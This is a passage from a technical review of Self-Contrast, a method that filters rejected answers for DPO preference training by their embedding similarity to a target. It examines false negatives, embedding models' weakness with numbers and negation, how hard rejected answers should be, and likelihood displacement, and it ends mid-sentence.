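However, a ranking needs all 32 responses, whereas a developer with a reward model can check responses one at a time and stop after finding enough bad ones. If 70% of samples are worse than their targets, as the ratings in Yang and colleagues' experiment imply, finding one true negative takes 1.4 samples on average. Sampling and scoring them takes about a sixth as much arithmetic as sampling and embedding 32. With eight rejected answers per prompt, the two approaches take about the same amount of arithmetic, because the similarity filter discards three quarters of the responses. The filter's real advantage is therefore that a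 developer can use it without a reward model that suits the task or the preference data to train one.

### The assumption about good answers

Liu and colleagues assume that good answers are more alike than bad ones, which they call the "Consistent Positive" assumption. Formally, they assume $\sigma_1 \ll \sigma_2$, where $\sigma_1$ is the spread of the training updates that preferred answers produce and $\sigma_2$ is the spread of those that rejected answers produce. They then hypothesise that a response similar to the target is more likely to be acceptable.

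That second step does not follow from the first. The spreads describe how answers move a model's parameters, while the filter measures distances between text vectors. Even if good answers formed a tight cluster and bad ones were widely scattered, some bad ones could still fall inside the cluster. The filter works only if, among the responses to one prompt, those more similar to the target are more likely to be acceptable. This was true on average in the data of Liu and colleagues, where the precision of the rejected set rose as they kept a smaller share. Their three examples suggest that the relationship varies a lot from prompt to prompt.

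The first example is a request for English swear words. Liu and colleagues assume that people always prefer a refusal. Refusals use similar wording, so if the target is a refusal, the filter should drop most of the other refusals and keep the lists of swear words as rejected answers. This is the intended result, but the example doesn't illustrate well that bad answers vary, since lists of English swear words would overlap heavily. The result also depends on the target. If the approved answer were a list, perhaps for someone learning English, the same filter would keep the refusals as rejected answers.

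The second example is the tennis-ball problem, where a wrong answer can be closer to the target than a correct one.

The third example, advice on insomnia, has no standard answer, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They expect good answers to be detailed, well organised and on topic, and bad ones to be short, disorganised and partly irrelevant. Good answers would then resemble the target mostly in form. Suppose the target recommends a regular bedtime and less caffeine. A response that recommends cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia could be better advice but share few of the target's words. A response that repeats the target and adds "have a few glasses of wine before bed" would be much closer to the target.

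The assumption is weakest for prompts with many good answers, such as a request for a poem about autumn. If the target is about falling leaves, there is no reason to expect a good poem about fog to be closer to it than a bad poem about leaves. When similarity is unrelated to quality, the filter keeps a random quarter of the responses, and false negatives are as common in that quarter as before. If the target is conventional, the filter can even do harm by dropping conventional poems and keeping original ones, which training then discourages.

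### Eight answers to the tennis-ball problem

The table extends the earlier tennis-ball example to eight sampled responses. The target is still "Two cans hold 2 × 3 = 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. Roger has 11 tennis balls." The responses and their similarities to it are invented.

| Response | Similarity (invented) | Kind | Filter with $a$ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cans hold 2 × 3 = 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 12. Roger has 12 tennis balls. | 0.98 | Hard negative | Drops it |
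| The two cans hold 2 × 3 = 6 balls. 5 + 6 = 11, so Roger has 11 tennis balls. | 0.97 | False negative | Drops it |
| Roger has 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 tennis balls. | 0.89 | True negative | Drops it |
| Roger has 5 + 2 = 7 tennis balls. | 0.88 | True negative | Drops it |
| He buys 6 more balls, so now he has 11. | 0.86 | False negative | Drops it |
| 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 balls. | 0.84 | True negative | Drops it |
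| Tennis balls are usually yellow and come in cans. | 0.66 | Weak negative | Keeps it |
| First can: six, seven, eight. Second can: nine, ten, eleven. | 0.62 | False negative | Keeps it |

The filter removes two of the three correct answers, as intended. But it also drops the answer that ends in 12, the most useful rejected answer of the eight, and keeps the correct answer that counts up to eleven.

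Before filtering, five of the eight responses were true negatives, a precision of 62.5%. After filtering, one of the remaining two was, a precision of 50%. The filter did better than this on average for Liu and colleagues, but a developer could find individual prompts like this one in any large dataset. A false negative that the filter keeps is easier to notice than a hard negative that it drops, because someone reading a sample of the training pairs can find it. Finding the dropped hard negatives requires reading the discarded responses as well.

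### Numbers, negation and false statements

The similarity of 0.98 for the answer with the wrong number is invented, but research on embedding models suggests that a high value is realistic. None of the studies below reports results for UAE-Large-V1, though some cover models of about the same size.

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) built 1,000 questions about finance, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For example, one question asks who owns over 15% of a company, and the answers give an investor a stake of 20% or 5%. Across 13 embedding models and several number formats, the right answer's embedding was closer to the question's 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, and smaller models of the older encoder type averaged 51%.

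This test is harder than the filter's task in one respect, because an embedding model must relate "over 15%" to a different number. In the filter, the target contains the right number, so the shared text raises the similarity of a response with the same number. But this increase reflects the digits more than the quantity. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) compares phrases such as "2.5 meters" and "3 meters" in 24 embedding models. In both models that it examines most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". The 24 models correctly identified which of two measurements was nearer to a third 68% of the time on average, and the best model did so 75% of the time. Reweighting the components of each vector to fit this task helped only slightly. So the filter cannot reliably tell a small slip from a large one, and it gives a wrong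 total much the same similarity as the right one.

Negation causes a similar problem. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negation. With mxbai-embed-large-v1, a model about as large as UAE-Large-V1, the negation had a similarity of 0.93 and the paraphrase only 0.89. A larger test used sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner in 52% of the pairs rated roughly equivalent, and in about 23% of the pairs rated most similar. The filter would therefore usually drop a response that copies the target's advice and inserts "not". Developers can train embedding models to be more sensitive to negation, as *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) does, but such a model would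 still have trouble with numbers.

False statements in fluent prose are even harder to detect. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested whether similarity to a source document can reveal answers that contradict the document or go beyond it. Similarity completely separated faithful answers from wrong ones when the wrong ones came from other questions. On HaluEval, a benchmark of plausible false answers written by ChatGPT, a cut-off that caught about 95% of the false answers also flagged every faithful one. GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge the same kind of answers, caught 67% of the false ones and flagged 7% of the faithful ones. With a cut-off set to catch the same 67%, the embedding method would still have flagged about 78% of the faithful answers.

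*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) comes closest to the filter's situation because it compares responses with a reference answer. A judge model decided whether each biographical response showed real knowledge of the person. The average similarity to the reference was 0.88 for the 84,518 responses that passed and 0.80 for the 43,831 that failed. The passing responses were therefore closer to the reference on average, as Self-Contrast requires. But the two groups overlapped so heavily that no cut-off could replace the judge, since an invented biography of a computer scientist still resembles a real one. This fits the results of Liu and colleagues. A similarity filter can improve a rejected set as a whole and still be unreliable about any particular answer.

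### Topic, wording, length and format

Cao concludes that the tested models give more weight to topic and syntax than to negation. Topic matters less for the filter, because all the responses answer the same prompt and most are on topic. Shared wording probably decides much of the ranking among the on-topic responses. In 500 pairs of model responses, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that embedding similarity correlated at 0.63 to 0.65 with measures of shared information and of shared words and phrases. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) found that style has an effect too, with texts on one topic spreading out further in the vector space when their style varies. Correct answers in an unusual form are therefore the false negatives most likely to get through the filter.

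Findings conflict on whether text length affects embeddings. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cut 20,000 comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and measured the comments' average similarity to one another at each length. With a model from the widely used BGE family, the average rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150, although the authors and topics stayed the same. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) concluded the opposite after finding that no single number in the vectors correlated strongly with text length.

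The second finding doesn't rule out the first, because many weak correlations can add up. In the comments study, longer texts lay closer to the average direction of all the vectors, with a correlation of 0.60 for BGE. If the same is true of model responses, short answers will tend to be less similar to the target than long ones of equal quality, and the filter will keep too many of them as rejected examples. DPO could then teach the model to write longer answers instead of better ones. Nobody has measured this for Self-Contrast, but comparing the average length of the kept responses with that of all the responses would be an easy check. The effect may fade for answers much longer than 150 words. In the 500 response pairs, where similarity was measured with a newer and larger embedding model, its correlation with response length was only 0.075.

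Formatting had little effect in those pairs either. The correlation was 0.139 for lists and about zero for headers, even though people relied on such features when they judged how similar two responses were in form. This weakens the insomnia example, in which Liu and colleagues count on good answers sharing bullet points and clear organisation, because a filter based on that embedding model would hardly detect either.

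### Answers longer than 512 tokens

UAE-Large-V1 accepts at most 512 tokens, according to Together AI, but responses in Self-Contrast can be four times as long. Embedding software commonly discards the excess without warning (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026), so the vector represents only the start of the answer. If two long solutions share their first 512 tokens but reach different results, they have the same similarity to the target, and their order in the ranking is arbitrary.

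The average Nectar response is 256 tokens long, well within the limit. Long explanations, programs and step-by-step proofs often exceed it, and their decisive error may well come late. Before using the filter, a developer should count how many targets and responses are over the limit.

One remedy is to split a long text into chunks. *Beyond Job Titles* (2026), a study of job advertisements, embeds each chunk separately, scales the vectors to equal length, averages them weighted by token count, and rescales the result. The average covers the whole text, but a single wrong line affects it even less when there are many chunks. The other remedy is to use a newer embedding model. *SkillRet* (2026) lists several that accept between 8,000 and 41,000 tokens, including Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which is about twice the size of UAE-Large-V1.

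### Cutting by rank or at a fixed similarity

Self-Contrast drops the same fraction of responses for every prompt. The alternative is to drop every response above a fixed similarity. *RzenEmbed* (Jian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed threshold when training a model that searches text, images and video. The training contrasts each correct search result with many wrong ones, but leaves out any supposedly wrong result whose similarity to the correct one exceeds 0.95.

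A rank cut is useful because absolute similarities are hard to interpret. In the study of comments, two random comments had an average similarity of 0.11 with one embedding model, 0.52 with another and 0.92 with a third. A cut-off of 0.95 would remove only near-copies with the first model, but with the third it would be barely above the average for random comments. A rank cut is also unaffected by anything that raises or lowers all the similarities for a prompt equally, such as the prompt's topic.

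The disadvantage is that a rank cut always keeps something, even when every response is good. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the responses to a prompt are acceptable. Even if the filter ranked them perfectly, the precision of what it keeps could be no higher than

$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{1-q}{a}\right).$$

If the filter keeps 25% of the responses, a perfect ranking could exclude all the false negatives as long as no more than 75% of the responses are acceptable. If 90% are acceptable, at most 40% of the rejected answers can be true negatives, and if the model always answers correctly, none can. The labels are therefore worst for prompts the model already answers well. If the filter keeps 75%, as Liu and colleagues do for HH-RLHF, false negatives are unavoidable once more than a quarter of the responses are acceptable.

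A fixed threshold can leave such a prompt without any rejected answers, which is the right outcome. In the tennis-ball table, a threshold of 0.95 would drop only the first two responses, and four of the remaining six would be true negatives. But Jian and colleagues did not test their 0.95 threshold separately, as they did several other parts of their method. Their setting also differs from Self-Contrast's, because their wrong results come from other examples in the training batch and many have nothing to do with the search. Self-Contrast compares answers to the same question, so high similarities are much more common and are weaker evidence that an answer is acceptable.

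A developer could combine the two by ranking the responses within each prompt and skipping prompts where even the least similar response is very close to the target. To set that limit, the developer would need to check a sample of answers by hand for the embedding model and dataset in use. This method would remove many of the easy prompts that have one standard answer, but not prompts where the model writes good answers that look nothing like the target.

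## How hard the rejected answers should be

A similarity filter removes near-misses along with acceptable answers, because both resemble the target. The harm to the dataset depends on how much more a model learns from a near-miss than from a plainly bad answer. There are good reasons to expect a large difference, but few experiments have varied the hardness of the rejected answers without also changing how many are mislabelled.

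### Why a near-miss should teach more

*Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) gives a typical example of a near-miss. The rejected solution correctly calculates a discounted total of $10.80 in its first four steps, then uses the pre-discount price in the final subtraction.

The DPO loss concentrates training on a slip like this. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens,

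$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_k \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}),$$

where $y_k$ is token number $k$ and $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before it. If the preferred and rejected answers begin with the same words, the terms for those words are equal, and they cancel when the loss subtracts one sum from the other. In the tennis-ball problem, the target and the answer that ends in 12 are identical up to "5 + 6 =". Training therefore acts on the choice between 11 and 12 and on what follows it.

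The answer about the colour of tennis balls differs from the target at the first word, so the model can lower the loss on that pair by becoming less likely to begin with "Tennis balls are usually", without getting any better at addition. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) describes the same shortcut in models that process images. A model can tell a drastically altered rejected image from the right one without attending to the details.

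A pair's weight in the DPO update falls as the reward gap between its two answers grows, so an easy pair soon loses its influence, while a near-miss keeps more of it. False negatives also keep a high weight, so a developer can't use the weight to tell them from hard negatives.

### Rejecting answers at different reward levels

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied both the chosen and the rejected response. They took four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, sampled 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt they picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and the five closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Pairing each response with every lower-scoring one gave 21 datasets per model, and 84 trained models in all.

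They compared the models on AlpacaEval 2, a test with 805 instructions in which a language model compares each answer with a reference model's. The figures below are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's bias toward long answers.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 23.75% and reached 48.18% when the preferred answer was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer two below. The usual method, pairing the best and worst of five samples, gave 45.23%. Pairing the best and worst of all 200 gave 43.11%. That result rose 5 points, to 48.12%, when the best answer was still preferred but the rejected answer was two standard deviations below the mean instead of the worst.

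Pairs with a small gap did badly. When the preferred answer was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer was one above, the win rate was only 34.63%.

Xiao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples per prompt. The table covers the runs in which the preferred answer was the highest-scoring one:

| Position of the rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.01% |
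| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.09% |
| One below | 48.27% |
| At the mean | 48.21% |
| One above | 42.32% |
| Two above | 28.42% |

The win rate changes by less than a point as the rejected answer moves from two standard deviations below the mean, the position Xiao and colleagues stress, up to the mean. That difference is within the sampling error of a test with 805 questions. The drops at either end of the table are much larger. In the runs where the preferred answer was two standard deviations above the mean instead, the win rate fell more over the same range, from 50.71% to 46.79%, but rejecting the lowest answer was still clearly worse, at 39.35%.

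An answer two standard deviations below the mean is also too poor to count as a near-miss, since only about 2% of the model's answers are worse if the scores follow a normal distribution. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using the very worst answer as the rejected one, but it doesn't show that near-misses work better than ordinary bad answers.

### The worst of five

Drawing 200 samples per prompt is impractical for most developers, so Xiao and colleagues suggest picking five responses at random and rejecting the one with the lowest score. The preferred answer is still the best of all the samples. With this rule, all four models generally improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, though Llama-3-8B-Instruct got slightly worse between 100 and 200.

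Xiao and colleagues describe the worst of five answers as a stand-in for the answer two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The difference hardly matters, because both positions are on the plateau. The worst of 32 averages about 2.1 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 200 about 2.7.

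These distances fit the results of the usual best-and-worst recipe. Its win rate rose from 45.23% with 5 samples to 46.88% with 20, then fell to 42.98% with 60 and 42.01% with 400. A larger sample improves the preferred answer, so the more extreme rejected answer more likely caused the decline.

In a dataset with fixed targets, only the advice about the rejected answer applies. If similarity to the target ranked answers exactly as a reward model does, a random draw from the lowest quarter would average 1.3 standard deviations below the mean, which is well inside the plateau. Similarity is a much noisier measure of quality, so the real average will be closer to the mean.

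### Why the extremes do badly

Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor results of training with the worst answers as the rejected ones to overfitting. They tracked training loss on six datasets, and it was lowest on the one that paired the best and worst answers. Yet models trained on that dataset did worse than those trained with a moderately bad rejected answer. This fits the shortcut described above, in which the model learns to recognise an obvious flaw and little else.

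Their mathematical explanation is less convincing. They put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss and argue that a large difference in score leaves little to learn. But the DPO loss uses implicit rewards, which start at zero for every pair, however far apart the reward model's scores are. A simpler explanation may be that the worst of several hundred answers is broken in a way the model would almost never repeat.

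At the other end of the table, an answer one standard deviation above the mean is better than about 84% of what the model writes. Rejecting it teaches the model to avoid better answers than it usually writes. The reward model is also more likely to rank two answers wrongly when their scores are close. So the poor results of close pairs don't prove that the pairs were too hard to learn from, because many of the rejected answers were good and some of the labels were probably wrong.

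*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows this limit in a controlled setting, where the researchers could shrink all the differences in true reward at once. They chose the rejected answers so that the comparisons connected the possible answers as well as they could. This raised accuracy when the differences were large, but when the differences were small, no choice of rejected answers made learning succeed.

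### How much the rejected answer matters at all

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that the preferred answer had far more influence than the rejected one. The researchers used a reward model to rank five answers from various sources for each prompt. They then held one side of the pair fixed, varied the other, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the resulting pairs. The table shows the model's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on 41,633 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The model scored 12.7% before this training.

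| Quality of the answer that varies | Rejected, with the best answer preferred | Preferred, with the worst answer rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5% | – |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Best | – | 36.5% |

Changing the rejected answer moved the result by 2.9 points, compared with 10.7 for changing the preferred answer. In another test, Pan and colleagues kept the preferred answers the same and widened the gap in reward by choosing worse rejected answers. This added only 0.8 points in one comparison and 1.4 in another.

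These results seem to conflict with those of Xiao and colleagues, who gained 5 points by changing only the rejected answer. Much of the difference arises because the two studies tested different ranges. Among five draws from a normal distribution, the second best averages 0.5 standard deviations above the mean and the worst averages 1.16 below. Most of the rejected answers in Pan and colleagues' experiment were therefore probably on the plateau. This comparison is rough because their answers came from several models.

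Pan and colleagues also derive the distribution that minimises the DPO loss when the preferred and rejected answers are independent draws. Write $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the distributions they come from. The optimum is

$$p_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_w(y \mid x)}{p_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Where preferred answers are very rare, the fraction is close to zero whether the rejected set has many answers of that kind or few, so adding more nonsense to the rejected set barely changes the optimum. Rejected answers have the most influence where preferred answers are common. False negatives fall there, and so do near-misses if the model treats them much like good answers, so the most influential rejected answers are also the hardest to label correctly.

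If the developer keeps the targets fixed and samples new rejected answers from the current model throughout training, the DPO update approximately matches supervised fine-tuning on the targets, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The earlier calculation showed this only for the first step. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, this form of DPO scored 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for further supervised fine-tuning. On a smaller dataset, the scores were 19.0% and 18.7%.

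So a model's own answers add little when the developer uses them as rejected answers without selecting among them. Filtering may still help, because the approximation behind this result assumes that the rejected answers follow the model's own distribution, and filtering changes that distribution.

### Similar and dissimilar pairs

*REAL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also measures hardness by embedding similarity, as the Self-Contrast filter does, but uses pairs that people had already ranked. It embeds each answer by averaging the language model's last hidden vectors (its internal representation of the text) over the answer's tokens, leaving out the prompt. It calls pairs with similar answers "hard" and pairs with dissimilar answers "easy".

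They sorted the pairs in HH-RLHF by similarity and trained on the more similar half, the less similar half or a random half. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 100 test prompts with those of the model before DPO. Llama2-7B won this often:

| Training pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar half | 72% | 80% |
| Random half | 67% | 76% |
| Similar half | 66% | 78% |

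None of the differences in the table is conclusive alone. With 100 prompts and standard errors of up to 0.045, the 90% margin of error is about 0.07, or 7 percentage points. The paper gives it as 0.0074, which would make every difference meaningful, but this must be a misplaced decimal point.

The overall pattern is more persuasive, since the dissimilar half beat the similar half for all three models on both tasks, by 4 points on average. But the similar half did better than the random half in three of the six comparisons and worse in the other three, so the win rates don't support the paper's claim that similar pairs do worse than random ones.

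The two halves of HH-RLHF also contain different prompts, which could explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using SHP2, a collection of Reddit questions with several answers each, usually three in their version. They could then choose similar and dissimilar pairs of answers to the same question. Readers' votes determine which answer in a pair counts as better.

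They added an intermediate choice, called "centroid" pairs. A clustering algorithm divides the answers to a question into two groups, and the pair consists of the answer closest to the centre of each. For all three models, the average gap in implicit reward between the better and worse answers in the test data was largest with centroid pairs, followed by dissimilar, random and similar pairs. For Llama2-7B, the gaps were 3.65, 3.28, 3.18 and 2.85.

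With only three answers, however, one group contains a single answer and the other contains two. Those two are equally far from their centre, so the choice between them is arbitrary. In practice, the method mostly avoids the most similar pair of answers and takes one of the other two pairs. Its success is a reason to leave out very similar pairs, but it is little evidence that a carefully chosen middle is valuable.

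A large reward gap also doesn't guarantee good answers. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 SHP2 prompts, the model trained on dissimilar pairs lost to its starting model more often than any other model did. The centroid model won most often.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of similar pairs to labelling errors. They had GPT-4 relabel 200 pairs from each HH-RLHF subset, and its labels matched the originals most often for dissimilar pairs and least often for similar ones. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this if similar answers tend to be close in quality. Under this model, when the true rewards of two answers differ by only 0.2, a person picks the worse one 45% of the time.

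Disagreement with GPT-4 doesn't prove that the original label was wrong, but it makes mislabelling a plausible cause. It may not be the only one. The researchers had already removed SHP2 pairs in which the better answer's vote score was less than 1.5 times the other's. That should have excluded many close calls, yet the most similar pairs still gave the smallest gaps.

### Experiments with known wrong answers

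Tasks with a single correct answer remove most of the doubt about labels. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on long sums that it solved in at most a quarter of its attempts. A program checked every answer, so the preferred answer in each pair was correct and the rejected one was incorrect.

Training on randomly chosen pairs raised the share of test questions the model solved on a single attempt from 10.63% to 29.56%. When the researchers instead chose pairs using the model's judgements of its own solutions, it solved 34.94%. The labels were correct in both cases, so which answers go into a pair can matter even without false negatives.

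This doesn't show that near-misses are better, because Hiss and colleagues also changed the preferred answer, choosing the correct solution that the model rated highest. For the rejected answer, they chose the wrong solution that it rated lowest, which is the opposite of a near-miss. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone reached 30.19%, so the random pairs added nothing to it. The supervised model also found a correct answer within eight attempts on 73.0% of questions, compared with about 61% for both DPO versions.

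Yang, Li and Wang (2026), in *DIARC*, used near-misses as rejected answers. They worked on ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They made some rejected answers by altering the correct grid, for example by shifting the whole pattern, thinning its shapes or adding noise to 5% of the cells. They made others by reversing part of the rule, or having GPT-5.4 edit it, and using the output of the changed rule.

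The researchers compared four ways of altering the grid. Across five benchmarks and three models, these raised the average score by 1.66 to 2.04 points over supervised fine-tuning. Much of that gain came from one small benchmark, which must have about 46 puzzles because its scores move in steps of 2.17 points. Without it, the average gains are 0.8 to 1.3 points.

Yang and colleagues did not train a comparison model with nonsense grids, so the gains could come from adding DPO with any wrong grid. The small differences between the four kinds of alteration don't suggest that any particular kind of near-miss is essential.

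*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) comes closest to varying hardness alone. It is about code completion, where a model fills a gap in a program. The wrong completions came from leading commercial or research models. The researchers sorted them by "fool rate", which measures how hard they are to recognise as wrong, and took 5,000 each from the easy, medium and hard ranges. The three sets had the same mix of programming languages and error types.

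After training on the easy set, 32.7% of test completions matched the correct code exactly, compared with 37.4% after the medium set and 37.7% after the hard set. Most of the benefit came from leaving out the easiest wrong answers. The largest gain, 8 points, was for import statements, which load other software. For the other error types, exact matches levelled off between medium and hard, and the completions became slightly less similar to the correct code. The judges may also have passed some completions in the hard set because they were acceptable, which would hide part of the benefit of real hard negatives.

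### When training lowers the preferred answer

Even with a correct label, DPO can make the preferred answer less likely. The loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. This happened in SPIN's first round on Mistral-7B. For example, if training halves the preferred answer's probability and divides the rejected answer's by ten, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.62. That is slightly lower than the 0.63 from doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the rejected answer's.

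Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The average log-probability of the preferred answers falls even though the loss is also falling. Displacement is harmless unless the lost probability goes to bad answers instead of equally good ones.

Razin and colleagues produced both outcomes with single prompts and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. Much of that probability moved to variants such as "yes". When they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and forms of "Yes" were among the words whose probability rose most.

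A simplified example shows how this can happen. A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its hidden vector and that word's vector. Training on a pair moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, and the word vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (2, −1) for "Never" and (0, 2) for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is (0, 1), because their shared first component cancels. Adding (0, 1) to the hidden vector leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers "Never" by 1 and raises "Yes" by 2, so probability shifts from "No" to "Yes".

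### The CHES score

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of which pairs cause displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $h_k(y)$ be the hidden vector that the model computes from the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of an answer $y$, and let $H(y) = \sum_k h_k(y)$ be the sum of these vectors over the answer. Then

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = H(y_w) \cdot H(y_l) - \lVert H(y_w) \rVert^2.$$

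The first term is large when the two answers have similar hidden vectors, and the second, which is subtracted, is the preferred answer's product with itself. A rejected answer identical to the preferred one scores zero, and one that has little in common with it scores far below zero. The higher the score, the more displacement the theory predicts. Because the score adds up vectors instead of averaging them, it also tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer than the preferred one. Razin and colleagues filter data with a version that corrects for length.

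They tested the CHES score by training on sets of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, ranking the sets by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement for every model. Training on pairs with high scores made the preferred answers much less likely, and training on pairs with low scores made them more likely.

Simpler measures such as edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) and the plain inner product of the two answers' last hidden vectors did not predict the effect. Razin and colleagues did not test the measure Self-Contrast uses, which is cosine similarity from a separate text-embedding model. A developer therefore can't assume that a similarity filter that removes near-copies of the target also removes the pairs that cause displacement.

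### Two refusals in one pair

The most striking case of displacement involved many false negatives. Razin and colleagues wanted to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two answers to each request and preferred a refusal to an answer that complied. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so they used a reward model to rank them.

Training lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. If any refusal counts as acceptable, the rejected answer in most of these pairs was a false negative. The other refusal scored higher, however, which made the rejected one a true negative by the reward-model test, so a developer who relied on that test would have found little wrong with the labels.

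Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented the fall in refusal rates and raised them instead. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more. The filter mostly retained pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer. Training separately on pairs of two compliant answers also caused harm, so the problem is not limited to rejecting good answers.

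### Disputed causes of displacement

Similarity between the answers may not be the only cause of the fall. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the fall to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply, and reduces the fall by adding a term to the loss. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a training step on one answer also changes the probability of its paraphrases. In the same way, lowering the probability of a rejected answer could also lower the probability of a target that resembles it.

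*Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected answer can dominate training because the loss uses the logarithm of each answer's probability. Dividing a rejected answer's small probability by ten widens the reward gap as much as multiplying the preferred answer's probability by ten, but a preferred answer that starts at 0.5 can at most double. This argument is strongest for short answers, since a long one starts with a tiny probability and has plenty of room to rise. It is compatible with Pan and colleagues' finding, because the quality of the rejected answer can matter little to the final score even when lowering its probability accounts for most of the change in the loss.

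### Separating hardness from mislabelling

The best evidence about hardness itself concerns rejected answers that are too easy. Xiao and colleagues got a lower win rate when they preferred the best of 200 answers and rejected the worst. Mislabelling can't explain this, because the labels were hardly in doubt. The code-completion experiment also showed a clear loss from using the easiest wrong answers. Neither experiment showed a comparable gain from going beyond medium difficulty to the hardest answers.

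Most of the evidence against similar pairs involves mislabelling. Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to it, and in Xiao and colleagues' close pairs, the rejected answers were better than the model's average. Displacement is a separate problem because it can occur even when every label is correct. Self-Contrast tested keeping different shares of the answers, but this changes both how hard the rejected answers are and how many are false negatives, so the test can't separate the two effects.

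For a developer who can check answers, the safest course is to remove the false negatives directly, keep the near-misses and watch whether the targets become less likely during training. Without such a check, keeping the near-misses helps only if their benefit outweighs the harm from the false negatives kept with them. Suppose a filter cuts the share of false negatives from 30% to 15%. By the earlier formula, the average update grows by a factor of 0.85/0.70, or about 1.21. For the developer to be better off without the filter, the model would have to learn at least 21% more per pair, on average, from the true negatives in the unfiltered set than from those in the filtered set.

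## Choosing how much to keep: the last 25 percent

In Self-Contrast, the balance between removing false negatives and keeping near-misses depends on $a$, the share of responses kept after filtering. Liu and colleagues tested a range of values, then used 25% for UltraChat and Nectar and 75% for HH-RLHF.

### Precision and quality as the share shrinks

They sampled 32 responses per prompt and built several datasets that differed only in the share of responses kept, from 100% (no filtering) down to 1/16 (the two responses least like the target). For each prompt, they paired the target with one kept response chosen at random.

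They measured the precision of each rejected set with the reward-model test, using Starling-RM-7B-alpha. They also trained a model on each dataset and scored it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

Precision rose as the share kept shrank. The trained model's quality rose at first, then fell when the share became very small. Liu and colleagues published these results only as plots and didn't name the dataset in their description of the test. In one sentence, they seem to say that performance fell over the whole range. That conflicts with their choice of 25% and with the plots themselves, where, according to their caption, only very small shares did harm.

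### The comparison with a reward-model filter

Liu and colleagues also used the reward model as the filter, choosing the rejected answer at random from the responses that scored lower than the target. Since they measured precision with the same reward model, this filter has a precision of 100% by construction. It also doesn't favor answers that look unlike the target, so it keeps hard and weak negatives in roughly the proportions the model produces. They treat this mix as the ideal and report that similarity filtering still falls short of it.

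To measure how far a similarity filter departs from the ideal mix, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of true negatives. If $P(i)$ is the share of one set that falls into category $i$, and $Q(i)$ the share of the other, the divergence is

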